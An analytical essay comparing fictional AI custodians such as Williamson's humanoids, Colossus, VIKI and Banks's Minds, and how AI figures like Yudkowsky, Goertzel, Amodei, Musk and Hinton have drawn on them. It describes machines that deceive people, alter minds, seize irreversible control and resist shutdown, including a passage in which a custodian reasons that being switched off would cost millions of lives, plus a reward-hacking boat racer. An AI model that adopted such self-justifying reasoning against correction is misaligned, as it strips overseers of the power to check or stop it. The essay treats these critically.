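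Banks told Conyers that the Culture was a symbol and "not a blueprint". Jacobs (2009) reports that when CNN asked Banks whether he would live there, he said that he would and called it his "secular heaven".

Banks also made the Culture's people easy to trust. Nearly all of them carry altered genes that make them healthier and somewhat cleverer, and he admits in his essay that they seem to have no real greed, paranoia, fanaticism or bigotry. He told Strange Horizons that humans would probably have to alter their own genes to have any chance of a society like the Culture. Banks never says that anyone in the Culture's past searched for genes like those Bakst asked Multivac to find, but he left most of its early history unwritten.

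## What the custodians have in common and where they differ

The Culture's Minds could do everything to their citizens that Jack Williamson's humanoids do to the people of Two Rivers, but they rarely do. The comparison below covers six custodians, mostly as they appear in their first stories.

| Custodian | Its instructions | How it got power | What it forbids | Does it deceive? | Does it alter minds? | Can people leave? | Can people switch it off? |
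|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | Serve, obey and guard people from harm | Free trials and contracts, then bankruptcy for anyone who refused | Nearly every risk, including driving, tools, sweets and sad novels | Yes, to keep people content | Yes, by surgery, drugs and hypnosis | No | No, not even their maker can |
| The Machines | Run the economy under the Three Laws | People took their advice because it worked | Nothing openly | Yes, if Susan Calvin is right | No | Not on Earth | Perhaps, but the Machines quietly prevent it |
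| Colossus | Defend the nation with its missiles | The President gave it the arsenal, and it threatened everyone else | War, sabotage and disobedience | Rarely, though it hides what it knows about plots | No | No | No, though a trick breaks it in the sequel |
| VIKI | The Three Laws | A network link to robots that people had bought | Going outdoors during the curfew, and resistance | Yes, until she takes over | Not people's, only the robots' | No | Only by destroying her |
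| Prime Intellect | The Three Laws | It learned to control matter | Permanent death | Not in the novel | Only on request | No | Early on, perhaps; later Caroline has to argue it into a crash |
| The Minds | None, though other AIs design them to enjoy living and learning | They grew up alongside the people of a rebel alliance | Very little, but a drone follows each killer | Sometimes, through Special Circumstances | Hardly ever, and a taboo forbids even reading them | Yes, alone or as a whole habitat | No |

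In most of these stories, people hand over much of the power themselves. They sign up for a free trial, follow good advice, give away missiles they are afraid of using, or buy a robot that babysits. Prime Intellect is the clearest exception because it takes power without being given it, starting when it saves an old woman's life.

A custodian that deceives people has less need to forbid them anything. The Machines can arrange for an opponent to fail without giving him an order. Colossus can enforce its orders with missiles, so it rarely lies.

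The custodians' instructions are a poor guide to how they treat people. Three of the six follow the Three Laws, and the results are a secretly managed economy, a curfew and a universe where nobody can stay dead. In *Perfect Servants*, Stoddard (2006) argues that the humanoids' Prime Directive makes the same basic points as the Three Laws. The Directive leaves out self-preservation, but the humanoids protect themselves anyway, because a wrecked humanoid cannot guard anyone. Stoddard traces the different outcomes to politics: Asimov's robots resemble government as liberals of the 1940s saw it, and Williamson's as conservatives did. That may well be true of the two authors, but within the stories, much of the difference comes from how each machine weighs a small risk against everything else a person wants.

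### One climb under three rules

Suppose a woman wants to climb a mountain, and the climb has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing her.

If a machine gives absolute priority to preventing harm, it forbids a woman to climb a mountain because she would be safer on her sofa. Her reasons for climbing would count only if the two options were equally safe. The machine must also forbid her to drive to the shops if a delivery is even slightly safer, and to take the stairs if a lift is. This holds even if the drive carries only a 1 in 10 million chance of death and the stairs 1 in 100 million.

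A weighing rule allows the climb if

worth of the climb > chance of death × what she would lose by dying

If she can expect to live another 40 years, or 14,600 days, the climb shortens her life by an average of 14.6 days. She may go if the climb is worth more to her than about two weeks of life. By the same calculation, the drive shortens her life by about two minutes and the stairs by about 13 seconds, so both are easily worthwhile.

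But somebody has to decide what the climb is worth. If the machine accepts the woman's own figure, it has little to do except make sure she knows the odds, as Mill's bystander does at the unsafe bridge. If it uses its own figure, based perhaps on how happy earlier climbers were, it may tell her that the summit is worth nine days and that she must stay at home. She cannot appeal, even if she has wanted to climb that mountain since childhood.

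Under a consent rule, she may go even if the chance of death is 1 in 2, provided she understands the danger and nobody else is at risk. The machine may stop her if she is likely to kick rocks onto a path below. Sledge came to want a similar rule after he saw what his humanoids had done. In the text that Moskowitz reprinted, Sledge says the Directive should have left people free "to risk their lives if they pleased".

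The humanoids give safety absolute priority. They would forbid the climb and offer a harmless, supervised walk in the park. Prime Intellect gives the same priority to preventing permanent death, but it satisfies that rule by letting the woman climb and fall, and then bringing her back.

The Minds follow a consent rule for their own citizens, including those who have no backup, and a weighing rule for other societies. Banks, the Culture's author, told Strange Horizons that from the beginning the Culture had to be able to prove with statistics that its interference was generally right. This is a stricter standard than VIKI sets herself, though the Culture still judges its own work.

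It is harder to say how the Machines, Colossus and VIKI would treat the climber, because climbing is not one of their main concerns. The Machines weigh harms across everybody and would probably leave her alone. VIKI does the same weighing, but her curfew would keep the climber indoors. Colossus gives absolute priority to preventing war and, in practice, to keeping its own power. Most sports have disappeared by the sequel, so climbing may have gone too.

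### Counting harm to humanity

A machine that protects humanity instead of each person could reasonably ignore the deaths from this climb. If a million people a year made it, about a thousand would die, out of a population of eight billion. The machine might even encourage climbing if it thought that danger kept the species bold. The robot Giskard sacrificed the Earth for a similar reason.

If a physicist wants to publish equations that have a one in a million chance of killing everyone, the expected harm is 8,000 deaths, or eight million times that of one climb. A machine that protects humanity would therefore allow the climb and silence the physicist, even though she is in no unusual danger herself. It would have some reason to do so, since Sledge's few pages of mathematics did ruin a planet.

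The climber can accept a risk to herself, but consent cannot settle the physicist's case because the risk is to eight billion people. The physicist cannot accept it on their behalf, and nobody could ask them all.

The same arithmetic can justify protecting the machine itself. If a custodian believes that its own destruction would add one percentage point to the chance of a war that kills everyone, it will conclude that switching it off would cause 80 million deaths on average, and that anyone who tries to switch it off is far more dangerous than any murderer. The Machines, Colossus and VIKI all reason roughly this way. The belief might be correct, but it comes from the machine whose survival is in question, and none of the three lets anyone else check it.

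### A bad definition of harm

In 1947, Astounding Science Fiction printed "With Folded Hands" with a line under the title that described serving mankind as good but protecting it as destructive. The simplest explanation for why protection is destructive in the story is that the humanoids define harm badly. They count being slightly overweight and reading a sad novel as harms, but not losing a hobby.

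This explains "Watchbird" even better, because a definition of murder that covers fishing and surgery was bound to cause trouble. It also explains some of what Prime Intellect does, since its definition of "human" excludes the inhabitants of four hundred worlds, which lets it shut them down without hesitation.

A better definition of harm would not be enough, though. Aurora would get her novels back, but she would still be locked out of the kitchen, because a knife can hurt her on any sensible definition. The climber would also stay at home, because any such definition would count death as a harm. In both cases, the fault is that the rule gives preventing harm absolute priority.

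The explanation fails for Colossus and VIKI, because nearly everyone agrees that nuclear war and extinction are harms. The machines in those two stories go wrong in how they try to prevent these harms.

A broader definition of harm might make things worse in the Machines' case. Calvin thinks they already count unhappiness and hurt pride as harms, and so keep their plans secret. If their makers added the distress people feel at losing control of their future, the Machines would have one more reason to keep those plans secret.

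### Kind masters and domination

Another explanation is that nobody should hold this much power, however kindly they use it. Philip Pettit calls such power domination, and holds that a slave is unfree even under a master who never gives orders. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a dominating power is in some sense unconstrained, so the master decides how to use it. Pettit and the historian Quentin Skinner revived an older republican tradition that treats domination as the primary political evil and defines freedom as its absence.

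An interview published by Persuasion gives an example from the American colonies in the 1760s. The British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act, a hated tax, but declared in a related act that it had the right to impose such taxes whenever it wished. The colonists no longer had to pay the tax, but they objected to living under what the interview calls a "kindly boss".

Pettit also uses Mary Wollstonecraft's description of wives who charmed their husbands into letting them do as they liked. As IEET's *Freedom* explains, such a wife might never meet any interference, but Pettit denies that she is free, because she has to keep her husband in a good mood. Underhill behaves much like her. While he is helping with the weapon, Sledge advises him to act as though he is slowly getting to like the humanoids, and after Sledge's operation he has to announce that he is perfectly happy. Even if this pleased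 the humanoids enough that they left him alone for the rest of his life, he would still have to keep up the act.

The humanoids interfere so often that they violate freedom on almost any view of it. The Culture is a better test because its Minds, like the humanoids, hold power that no citizen can check, but they have a sensible idea of harm instead of a bad one. Readers who would move there without misgivings probably blame the Directive for most of the damage in Two Rivers, while those who would still want an off switch agree, at least partly, with Pettit.

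The autopilot in *WALL-E* is roughly the reverse case. Its order is bad by the time a plant turns up, but Captain McCrea can switch it off and does so soon after discovering the order. The humanoids have both a bad rule and power that nobody can check, so Sledge tries for decades to stop them and fails. This suggests that unchecked power matters most when something else has gone wrong, though Pettit would think this view too generous to the masters.

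Domination does not easily explain why some custodians are so much worse than others. All six hold power that the people under them cannot properly control, but Aurora is miserable and most citizens of the Culture are not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that theorists generally agree that domination comes in degrees, which explains a little of the difference. The Minds disagree with one another, carry out votes and let people leave, so they probably dominate less than the humanoids' single brain does. Their restraint also comes partly from having little need to use their power. In a passage that The New Atlantis quotes from *The Player of Games*, crime in the Culture is rare partly because everybody has a terminal, which makes it hard to get away with anything.

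One argument for leaving the Minds unchecked is that if people could overrule them, greedy people could too. An archived article, *The Culture*, quotes a commentator who says that Banks took what is best in people and placed it "beyond corruption, which means out of human control". Sledge put the Central out of reach of warlords with the same hope. But this defence assumes that the machine is good to begin with. Banks could make sure of that because he was writing the books, whereas Sledge had to build a good machine and failed.

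### The loss of anything worth doing

Sledge calls the futility he found on Wing IV worse than war, and Caroline Hubert says much the same about life under Prime Intellect. Both think the trouble with a custodian is that it leaves people with nothing to do that matters.

In "The Evitable Conflict", members of the Society for Humanity complain that the Machines destroy initiative, and Asimov comes close to testing this. Each of the Earth's four regions has a Machine, but only Europe's population has fallen over the past half century. Europe's administrator, Madame Szegeczowska, says its men are tired and sleepy unless they manage to move to the Tropics. She compares Europe to ancient Greece at peace under Rome, and says, "It was a sort of death, but it was restful." In the Tropics, people are digging a canal and have built a new capital, and there are never enough workers.

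Europe is sleepy under the Machines but the Tropics are not, so the Machines themselves don't seem to destroy initiative. People probably stay energetic under a Machine as long as they have plenty left to build. The comparison is far from perfect, because Europe's more energetic men have moved to the Tropics, and the Tropics may one day run out of deserts to water.

Loss of purpose explains life on the starliner in *WALL-E* and much of Prime Intellect's world, but almost nothing about Colossus or VIKI. Colossus's subjects have sabotage to plan and a huge new computer to build, and VIKI rules for only a few hours.

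A society could take every power away from its machines and its people could still feel useless, as Gay's decision to give up the violin shows. Banks wrote in his essay that people hate to feel exploited but "also hate to feel useless", and that balancing freedom against the need to contribute is one of the most important tasks in running a contented civilisation.

### Consent after surgery

The humanoids could truthfully report that nearly everyone in their care is content. If 300 people in a town of 1,000 object to them and the humanoids operate on all 300, everyone in town will then say in a survey that they are content. The result would be the same if only three people had objected, so the survey can't be used to judge whether the care is any good.

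Banks gives another example, besides the drug glands, of how the Culture learns from discontent. People in the Culture can change sex over about a year by wanting to. If the Culture treated one sex better, more and more people would choose it, and the imbalance would reveal the unfairness. This check works only because nobody tampers with what people want.

The humanoids are most frightening because they alter people's minds. This is also why Clay Forester's happiness at the end of *The Humanoids* doesn't show that their rule is good. Daneel's plan to merge humanity into one mind is more disturbing than his advice to emperors for the same reason. The Machines, Colossus and VIKI do not alter people's minds.

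Altering a mind is not always wrong, but the reason for doing it matters. The humanoids justify forcing their service on Underhill by telling him that, like other human beings, he cannot tell good from evil, a reason that would allow them to operate on anybody. Banks gives a better reason in his example of a machine that does nothing but copy itself and might consume the universe. He suggests that wiser intelligences would want to change its software a little and make friends with it. Like the man who came to shoot Sledge, the machine has not agreed to be altered, but it is about to destroy everyone else, and rewriting it is gentler than blowing it up.

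### No way back

Charles Forbin warned the President before the handover that there would be no way of walking back from Colossus. Some simple numbers show why this matters. Suppose a new custodian has a 90 per cent chance of doing one unit of good every year and a 10 per cent chance of doing ten units of harm. Over a century, the average result of installing it permanently is

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10

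If people can switch off a bad custodian after one year, the average is

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 10 = 89

The permanent custodian is a bad bet and the reversible one is an excellent bet, even though both are equally likely to be good.

This explains the humanoids and Colossus well, because someone in each story sees the mistake and can no longer correct it. Sledge tries three times to return to Wing IV with weapons. He also publishes his discoveries on several other planets so that people there can defend themselves, but the humanoids always arrive too soon, because they believe people who know such dangerous science need protection most. The same objection applies to some of the rebels, such as Caroline, who crashes Prime Intellect without knowing whether anyone can restart it.

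When people cannot take power back from a custodian, that mainly makes its other mistakes worse. A custodian can do terrible things in a short time, as VIKI does, whose rule ends almost at once but still leaves people dead. The Culture's people probably could not take power back from the Minds, but most of them would not want to.

A switch also has a drawback that the calculations leave out, because somebody has to control it. Sledge feared warlords, and Colossus's designers feared that an enemy would bribe or frighten whoever could cancel a launch. The right to leave avoids some of this trouble because it lets each person end the arrangement for himself without giving anyone control of the machines. It would not work for Colossus, since a country that left and kept its missiles would bring back the danger Colossus was built to end.

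### When the danger is real

Everyone who objects to a custodian has to decide what to do about the danger it prevents, and in several of these stories that danger is real. Violent crime dropped under the watchbirds, Forester was building a bomb, and a new tyrant appeared within hours of Colossus's fall.

Asimov's Stephen Byerley makes a careful version of the argument. He says that people once fought over which royal family would dominate Europe, then over religion, then over colonies. Each question seemed to need a war to settle it, but war never did, and the quarrel faded when circumstances changed. He adds that the twentieth century's quarrels came with atomic weapons, so mankind could no longer survive long enough to wait them out without Machines. In his account, robots and space travel arrived just in time.

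Williamson invented the humanoids as a warning, but he was almost as pessimistic about people left to themselves. He told McCaffery that the struggle to survive had moved from individuals to larger groups, and that the most aggressive and least merciful groups would eventually win.

The case for a custodian is strongest when the danger falls on people who never accepted it and could not recover from it. That covers missiles, and perhaps rhodomagnetics, but not sweets or a climb that endangers only the climber. An author can make a danger as real as he likes, so the stories cannot show how often it would be worth giving up freedom for protection. But refusing every custodian is also dangerous, as the people of Wing IV found in their last war before the humanoids.

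## How AI researchers and company founders have used these stories

People who build or study AI have mostly used these stories to warn against a design or to describe a future they would like. They draw the warnings from Asimov, *Colossus* and *WALL-E*, and the hopeful futures almost entirely from Iain M. Banks.

### "3 Laws Unsafe"

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small American non-profit founded in 2000, used the film *I, Robot* to argue that Isaac Asimov's Three Laws would not make real machines safe. *3 Laws Unsafe* (2004), a notice seeking helpers that May, presented the campaign as a continuation of Asimov's own habit of finding flaws in the Laws. The institute announced a website of the same name on 15 July, the day before the film opened.

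*Singularity Institute Announces "3 Laws Unsafe" Campaign*, a press release posted by Emerson (2004), complains that people often take Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics seriously as a guide for future AI. Emerson, the institute's executive director, called the constraints in the film *I, Robot* "extremely dangerous" and wanted research into "a mind that is humane in nature" instead. The institute saw the film as a chance to interest more people in the promise and dangers of powerful AI, and the campaign's website offered articles, weekly polls and a reading list.

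*I, Robot* was an odd target for a campaign website warning that the Laws were unsafe, since the film already shows them going wrong when VIKI's robots beat down the Chicago police. The film's remedy is Sonny, a robot who can disobey the Laws and happens to be kind. But it doesn't explain how anyone could build a kind robot on purpose, which was the problem that interested the institute more.

According to The New Atlantis, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, objected that the Laws treat a robot as a free agent constrained by rules, which gives it every reason to look for loopholes. He wanted a machine that was friendly to begin with. He defined such a machine as one that would do what people ask, would not cause "involuntary pain, death, [bodily] alteration, or violation of personal environment", and would try to do something about these things when it saw them happening.

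The New Atlantis finds this definition almost identical to Asimov's first two Laws. The comparison is mostly fair, because the last part of the definition brings back the duty to prevent harm that caused so much trouble in the stories. But the word "involuntary" matters more than the essay acknowledges. Asimov's First Law would require a robot to keep Tal Mason, the hobbyist in Campbell's "The Machine", out of his home-made aeroplane even if he accepted the danger. Yudkowsky's machine would at least have a reason to let him fly, since he chose the risk, though a crash would hardly be voluntary.

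People were still invoking the Laws five years later. Singer (2009), in *Isaac Asimov’s Laws of Robotics Are Wrong*, objected first that they are fiction. Rodney Brooks, whose company iRobot took its name from Asimov's book, said his robots didn't obey the Laws because he could not build the Laws into them. Another roboticist, Daniel Wilson, complained that the Laws are in English and asked how anyone was supposed to program that. Wilson's objection no longer holds up well, because current language models take instructions in plain English, although they do not always follow them.

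Singer's main objection to Asimov's Laws is that the armed forces, which paid for much of the research, wanted robots that would kill people and would not obey just anyone. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will install the Laws, but it does not address stories about machine custodians, where the trouble starts after someone installs a protective rule that works.

In 2017 Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, proposed an update to Asimov's Laws. Robohub's *Isaac Asimov’s 3 laws of AI* (2017) discussed the proposal. Under Etzioni's rules, an AI system should be subject to the same laws as its human operator, should disclose that it is not human, and should not keep or reveal confidential information without permission from its source. The rules contain no general duty to prevent harm, so they would not require a machine to take away dangerous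 objects such as kitchen knives.

### The AI Nanny

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, has seriously proposed building a machine custodian to give humanity time to prepare for the "Singularity" he expected, a runaway growth in machine intelligence whose outcome nobody could predict. The machine in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) would watch the whole world, control a huge force of robots and stop people from developing technologies too dangerous for them. It would also help to abolish disease, scarcity and involuntary death.

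He argues that nobody can stop technology from advancing, that it lets fewer and less clever people do more and more damage, and that governments will be too slow to prevent this. He also thinks a limited guardian would be much easier to build than a vastly superhuman machine that stays friendly while it rewrites itself. The Nanny would be only somewhat cleverer than people, about as far above them as they are above apes. He compares it to government and finds both odious but necessary.

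Goertzel named no story from this tradition, but his readers did. One asked whether he had ever watched *Colossus: The Forbin Project*. Another expected several such machines to appear at about the same time, and immediately thought of Colossus and its Soviet counterpart, Guardian.

The Nanny has some protections that Colossus lacks. Its builders would strongly inhibit it from doing anything that a strong majority of people would reject if they knew about it beforehand. They would also tell it to listen to thoughtful people who believe it has misunderstood its goals, and to give up control within 200 years, whereas VIKI sets no date for ending her rule.

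These protections are weaker than they look. If a strong majority means two-thirds, the Nanny could do something that five billion of the world's eight billion people would oppose. It would also have to predict what people would oppose, and it could do that without telling them anything, much as Asimov's Machines act on what they think is good for people. After 200 years it would hand control to a more intelligent AI rather than back to people, though people would have used the time to work out what that AI should be like.

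Goertzel answers a long list of objections, often with good humour. Someone asks whether the builders would secretly make the Nanny obey only them. He replies that they would have reason not to, because anyone who suspected a secret password might torture them to get it. The designers of Colossus left out an override for a similar reason. He answers only "Oops" when someone asks what would happen if people noticed a fatal flaw after switching the Nanny on and could not undo it.

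He could reply, as he does to other objections, that the choice is between the Nanny and something worse. But he is least sure that the Nanny would interpret its instructions correctly, which matters most here. He admits that it might misinterpret even the instruction to keep an open mind about whether it is misinterpreting its instructions. In that case the 200-year limit offers little reassurance, since the Nanny would interpret that too.

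Goertzel also makes the time limit optional in his later journal paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012). He considers a Nanny that might delay the Singularity until people understand it better or might prevent it forever. A nanny leaves when the children have grown up, so the metaphor fits only the temporary version.

The New Atlantis objects that individual liberty would become meaningless under such a machine, and doubts that an AI without longings of its own could understand why people want to be free. It describes the Nanny as a machine that knows better than people what is good for them. That description is a little unfair to Goertzel. His main reason for the Nanny is that some people might kill a great many others, and Mill allowed force to prevent that. The description better fits the Nanny's wider duties, such as ending disease and scarcity.

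The essay then describes two pictures of life with superintelligent machines. In the hopeful one, machines do the work and people take up gardening, philosophy and art. It quotes John Adams, who wrote in 1780 that he had to study politics and war so that his sons could study mathematics and his grandchildren painting and music. The other picture is *WALL-E*, in which people with nothing to strive for sink into entertainment and food. According to The New Atlantis, both distort human nature, because people have base wants and high ambitions at once.

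*WALL-E* supports that conclusion better than it supports the gloomy picture, because its passengers take up farming on Earth after a lifetime of idleness.

### The Culture as a goal

Several heads of AI companies have described Banks's Culture as something to hope for. *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (Boucher and McAvan, 2026) collects their statements. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has called the novels "the best picture of a post-AGI future", meaning a future after AI has matched general human intelligence. Jeff Bezos called Banks "a huge personal favourite" when Amazon was planning a Culture television series, and Mark Zuckerberg chose *The Player of Games* for his book club in 2015.

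Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has used the books most extensively. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes how powerful AI might defeat most diseases, lift billions of people out of poverty and strengthen democracy, all within five to ten years. Near the beginning he says he wants to avoid "sci-fi" baggage because it makes people take such predictions less seriously, but at the end he discusses Iain M. Banks's novel *The Player of Games*.

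In the novel, a man from the Culture beats the emperor of Azad at a game so complex that each player's strategy reflects his politics. Amodei takes this to show that the Culture's values can win even in a contest designed by a ruthless society. He thinks something similar happens in reality, because people's basic intuitions about fairness, cooperation, curiosity and autonomy build on one another. People easily agree that children should not die of a preventable disease, and then that this applies to everyone's children. He expects many small steps like these to lead towards democracy and the rule of law, and he expects AI to speed them up.

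Dario Amodei's summary of Iain M. Banks's *The Player of Games* leaves out that the Culture's spies blackmailed its player, Gurgeh, into going to the Empire of Azad. Autonomy is one of the values on Amodei's list, and the Culture wins partly by violating Gurgeh's. Amodei's politics are also more conventional than Banks's. He wants consistent punishments and AI that helps people get what the law entitles them to, while the Culture has hardly any laws and relies on disgrace and slap-drones, machines that follow offenders to stop them from reoffending.

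Amodei does not ask for Minds to run the world, and says, for example, that he is not suggesting literally replacing judges with AI systems. But he shares Banks's answer to the worry that people will have nothing worthwhile to do. He writes that he might spend a day trying to get faster at biking up a mountain, and that he does not much care that somebody else is far better at it. The Hub in *Look to Windward* makes nearly the same point about climbers who find picnickers at the summit. Amodei finds it harder to say how people would earn a living, and offers only guesses.

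### Brautigan's poem

The title of Amodei's essay comes from a poem Richard Brautigan wrote in the late 1960s, when he was a writer-in-residence at the California Institute of Technology. The poem imagines a world where people no longer have to work and have returned to nature, "all watched over / by machines of loving grace". Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, observes that readers can't tell whether the poem is earnest, ironic or sinister, and thinks this is part of its lasting appeal.

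Amodei links to the poem in a footnote without discussing it. A critic at Continuations reads the essay's title and its closing pages on the Culture as signs of a deep longing to submit to gods. The critic asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, whom it most associated with the words "loving grace", and it answered Jesus Christ. This is thin evidence about what Amodei wants, and he warns in the essay against treating technology in religious terms. But both the title and the novel depict people in the care of machines, which the essay's argument does not call for.

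### Musk and his critics

Elon Musk has borrowed openly from Banks. In 2018 he described himself as "a utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks". He named two floating platforms where his rockets land after Banks's ships *Just Read the Instructions* and *Of Course I Still Love You*. According to The Freethinker (2023), he originally meant to call his brain implant the "neural lace", after a similar device in the Culture novels.

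In *Elon Musk Just Doesn't Understand the Sci-Fi Visions of Iain M. Banks*, Carroll repeats Stuart Kelly's question in *The Guardian* about whether Musk had read any of the books. *Apes do Read Banks, Elon, they Just Don't Understand Him* (2025), written for Lawyers, Guns & Money by a political scientist who has led at least ten class discussions of *The Player of Games*, is more forgiving of the earlier Musk. The political scientist writes that people often miss the politics of novels they love, and that it used to be possible to roll one's eyes at libertarians who admired the Culture for its computers.

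Walter (2026), in *Why Elon Musk can never understand Iain M. Banks*, starts from a standing joke that technology billionaires read science fiction's warnings as handbooks. He thinks Musk's case is more complicated, because Banks's Culture really is the life of automated luxury that Musk says he is building. Walter thinks Musk still misses something about the Culture, because of his class as well as his money.

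The Adam Smith Institute's *It's not Elon Musk with the misunderstanding here* answers one such critic, arguing that Musk and Bezos understand Banks better than the critic does. The institute favours free markets, and its argument is complicated by a remark it quotes from Banks, that he "pretty much" despised American libertarianism. His opinion doesn't settle how to read his novels, but it makes him a poor ally for advocates of free markets.

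Musk called himself an anarchist, and that part of his claim is defensible, but he has dropped the socialism from Banks's vision. That is hard to do, because in the Culture nobody owns the machines that produce everything, and the machines that can think are citizens, so a private company could not own a Mind.

VICE notes that the Culture looks a lot like the AI-run society that Musk has warned against. He could consistently answer that he fears bad machines and would welcome good ones. But Banks's novels can't help him get good ones, because they never explain how the Minds came to be kind. Everyone who uses the Culture as a goal has the same problem, because the novels describe how life might be once people had solved the hardest part, making the machines kind.

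Boucher and McAvan doubt that misreading is the whole explanation. They argue that the novels are ambivalent enough to be useful to the powerful, since Special Circumstances, the Culture's dirty-tricks department, does wrong for a greater good. On their account, this suits people who expect AI to cause upheaval soon and abundance later. The evidence for this suggestion is indirect. Hassabis praises the novels' picture of people living alongside AI, Amodei praises fairness and autonomy, and Musk likes anarchism and ship names, but none of them mentions Special Circumstances in these remarks.

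### Machines as mothers

At a conference in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that companies should give AI "maternal instincts" so that it would protect people as a mother protects her baby (Fortune, 2025). His proposal sounds very like a story about a custodian. TechCentral.ie (2026) later quoted him as wanting "AI mothers rather than AI assistants" because "you can't fire your mother".

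Hinton apparently did not take the idea from fiction, and Fortune connected it to Freud. But Jack Williamson traced his humanoids partly to a loving mother who kept him in a crib for too long. Most mothers protect their children but also want them to become independent, and a machine with only the protective instinct would be close to a humanoid.

Christian, who writes about AI and works with researchers at Oxford and Berkeley, compared machine care with fiction some months before Hinton spoke. He begins with Forster's "The Machine Stops" and Ray Bradbury's "The Veldt" (1950), in which a house feeds the Hadley family, rocks them to sleep and takes over the parents' role. He then goes through the methods researchers have used to give machines goals and asks how much each resembles care.

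In the oldest of these methods, reinforcement learning, a designer writes a formula that awards points, and the machine learns by trial and error to score as many as it can. It often finds a loophole. One program, which the researcher Amodei set up to earn points in a boat-racing game, left the course and kept circling a harbour to collect power-ups. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine infers a person's goal from what they do and adopts it. This is closer to care, because the stronger party serves the weaker one's goals.

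In a third method, people compare results. Researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by showing someone pairs of video clips and asking which looked more like a backflip. A few hundred answers, given over about an hour, were enough. Companies later trained chatbots the same way, using many people's preferences, which Christian compares to asking a focus group.

He points out that caring for people, especially children, takes more than adopting their aims, because a carer often has to refuse a request or physically stop someone. A machine that only served people's stated wishes would never become like the humanoids, but it would also give scissors to a toddler who asked for them. Whoever builds a machine that can refuse has to decide when it should, and the methods above do not settle that.

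Christian concludes from the killing of strong infants in Forster's story that a carer has to accept people as they are. The humanoids also fail to do this when they operate on people who dislike them.

### Whether a story can be evidence

In "The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence" (2007), Yudkowsky objected to using fiction as evidence about the future. When he brought up advanced AI, people often asked whether he meant something like the Terminator films, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He argued that an author has to choose one outcome and make it vivid, while a forecaster has to consider many outcomes and how likely each one is. Even people who know a story is invented may use it as the starting point for their predictions and not adjust far enough.

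Detail makes the problem worse, because each added detail makes a plot less likely to come true but tends to make it more convincing. If a plot needs ten independent things to happen and each is 80 per cent likely, the whole plot has about an 11 per cent chance of coming true. Amodei's use of *The Player of Games* is open to the same objection. Gurgeh beat the emperor because Banks decided that he would, so the game gives no reason to expect that decent societies will win real contests. The argument from shared intuitions has to be justified without it. *Colossus* likewise cannot show that Goertzel's Nanny would become a tyrant.

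A story can still show that a rule is bad. The claim that the Three Laws would keep people safe covers every situation, so one case in which a robot obeys them and does something terrible refutes it. Singer mentions Asimov's robots that recognise only one group of people as human, and so commit genocide while obeying the Laws. A reader can see that the Laws permit this without believing that it will happen. "3 Laws Unsafe" could use Asimov's stories in this way without breaking Yudkowsky's rule.

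Stories can also help people find out what they value, even if the machines in them are never built. Amodei defends his turn to science fiction by calling the genre "one of our only sources of expansive thought experiments about the future". The New Atlantis similarly treats its two pictures of life with machines as accounts of what people are like and what they long for. A year after his essay, Yudkowsky asked readers of Banks whether they would prefer the Culture without its Minds.

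An author chooses how a story presents its outcome as well as the outcome itself. Readers who finish *The Player of Games* cheering for the Culture have spent most of the book reading about torturers and slave-owners, and learn only on the last page who arranged Gurgeh's journey. They could test whether they approve of what the Minds did by imagining that Gurgeh had learned this too.

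## What studies show about fiction's effect on views of AI

Stories may change what people believe about AI, even if they cannot prove anything about real machines. Many films feature dangerous machines and many people worry about AI, but this does not show that the films caused the worry, because people may have other reasons for it and writers may be using fears that their audiences already had. Researchers have found only patchy effects of science fiction on people's views. Stories have clearer effects on AI models trained on them.

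### Where overprotection fits

*Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) sorts the ideas in 300 fictional and non-fictional works into four hopes, each paired with a fear. People hope to live much longer but fear losing their identity, and they hope to be free of work but fear becoming redundant. They hope that machines will satisfy their desires but fear that people will then stop needing each other, and they hope for power over their enemies but fear that the machines will turn on them. Cave and Dihal argue that the idea of control connects each hope with its fear.

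Their scheme has no separate category for machines that protect people too much. The humanoids mostly fit the fear of redundancy, since they leave Underhill with nothing to do, but they have also taken power over everyone. The passengers in *WALL-E*, who talk to each other through screens, fit the third pair. Colossus fits the fourth almost exactly, because a government builds it for defence and then has to obey it. Anyone using this scheme to count fears in fiction would spread custodians across several categories, alongside machines that simply hate people.

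*SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) used a language model, the sort of system behind a chatbot, to label the reasons for bad decisions by machines in 783 works. The most common label was misinterpreting instructions (14.8 per cent), closely followed by "utilitarian calculation" (14.6 per cent), which describes VIKI well. Self-preservation accounted for 5.1 per cent and lack of empathy for only 0.5 per cent. This suggests that fictional machines more often reason badly about their task than try to save themselves, but the counts are rough because the model worked from its memory of the stories.

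### What people say they fear

*Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) reports a later survey that asked 1,078 members of the British public about Cave and Dihal's eight ideas. The survey is now mainly of historical interest because people answered it before chatbots became part of ordinary life. Four of the ideas are relevant to custodians.

| Idea | Had heard of it | Concerned | Excited | Thought it likely |
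|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers do more tasks and make daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% |
| People rely too much on machines, which replace them in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
| AI becomes the perfect friend, ready to meet every desire | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% |
| Computers become more powerful than people | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |

The second idea comes closest to life under the humanoids, but its wording combines dependence with unemployment and loneliness, so someone who feared only for his job would count as concerned. More surprisingly, far more people were concerned than excited about the third idea, a friend who meets every desire, even though it sounds pleasant. Some of them may already distrust a machine that is too obliging.

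Only 14 respondents mentioned fiction, and one of them named *I, Robot*. This is weak evidence either way, because nobody had asked them where their ideas came from, and people can forget films that influenced them.

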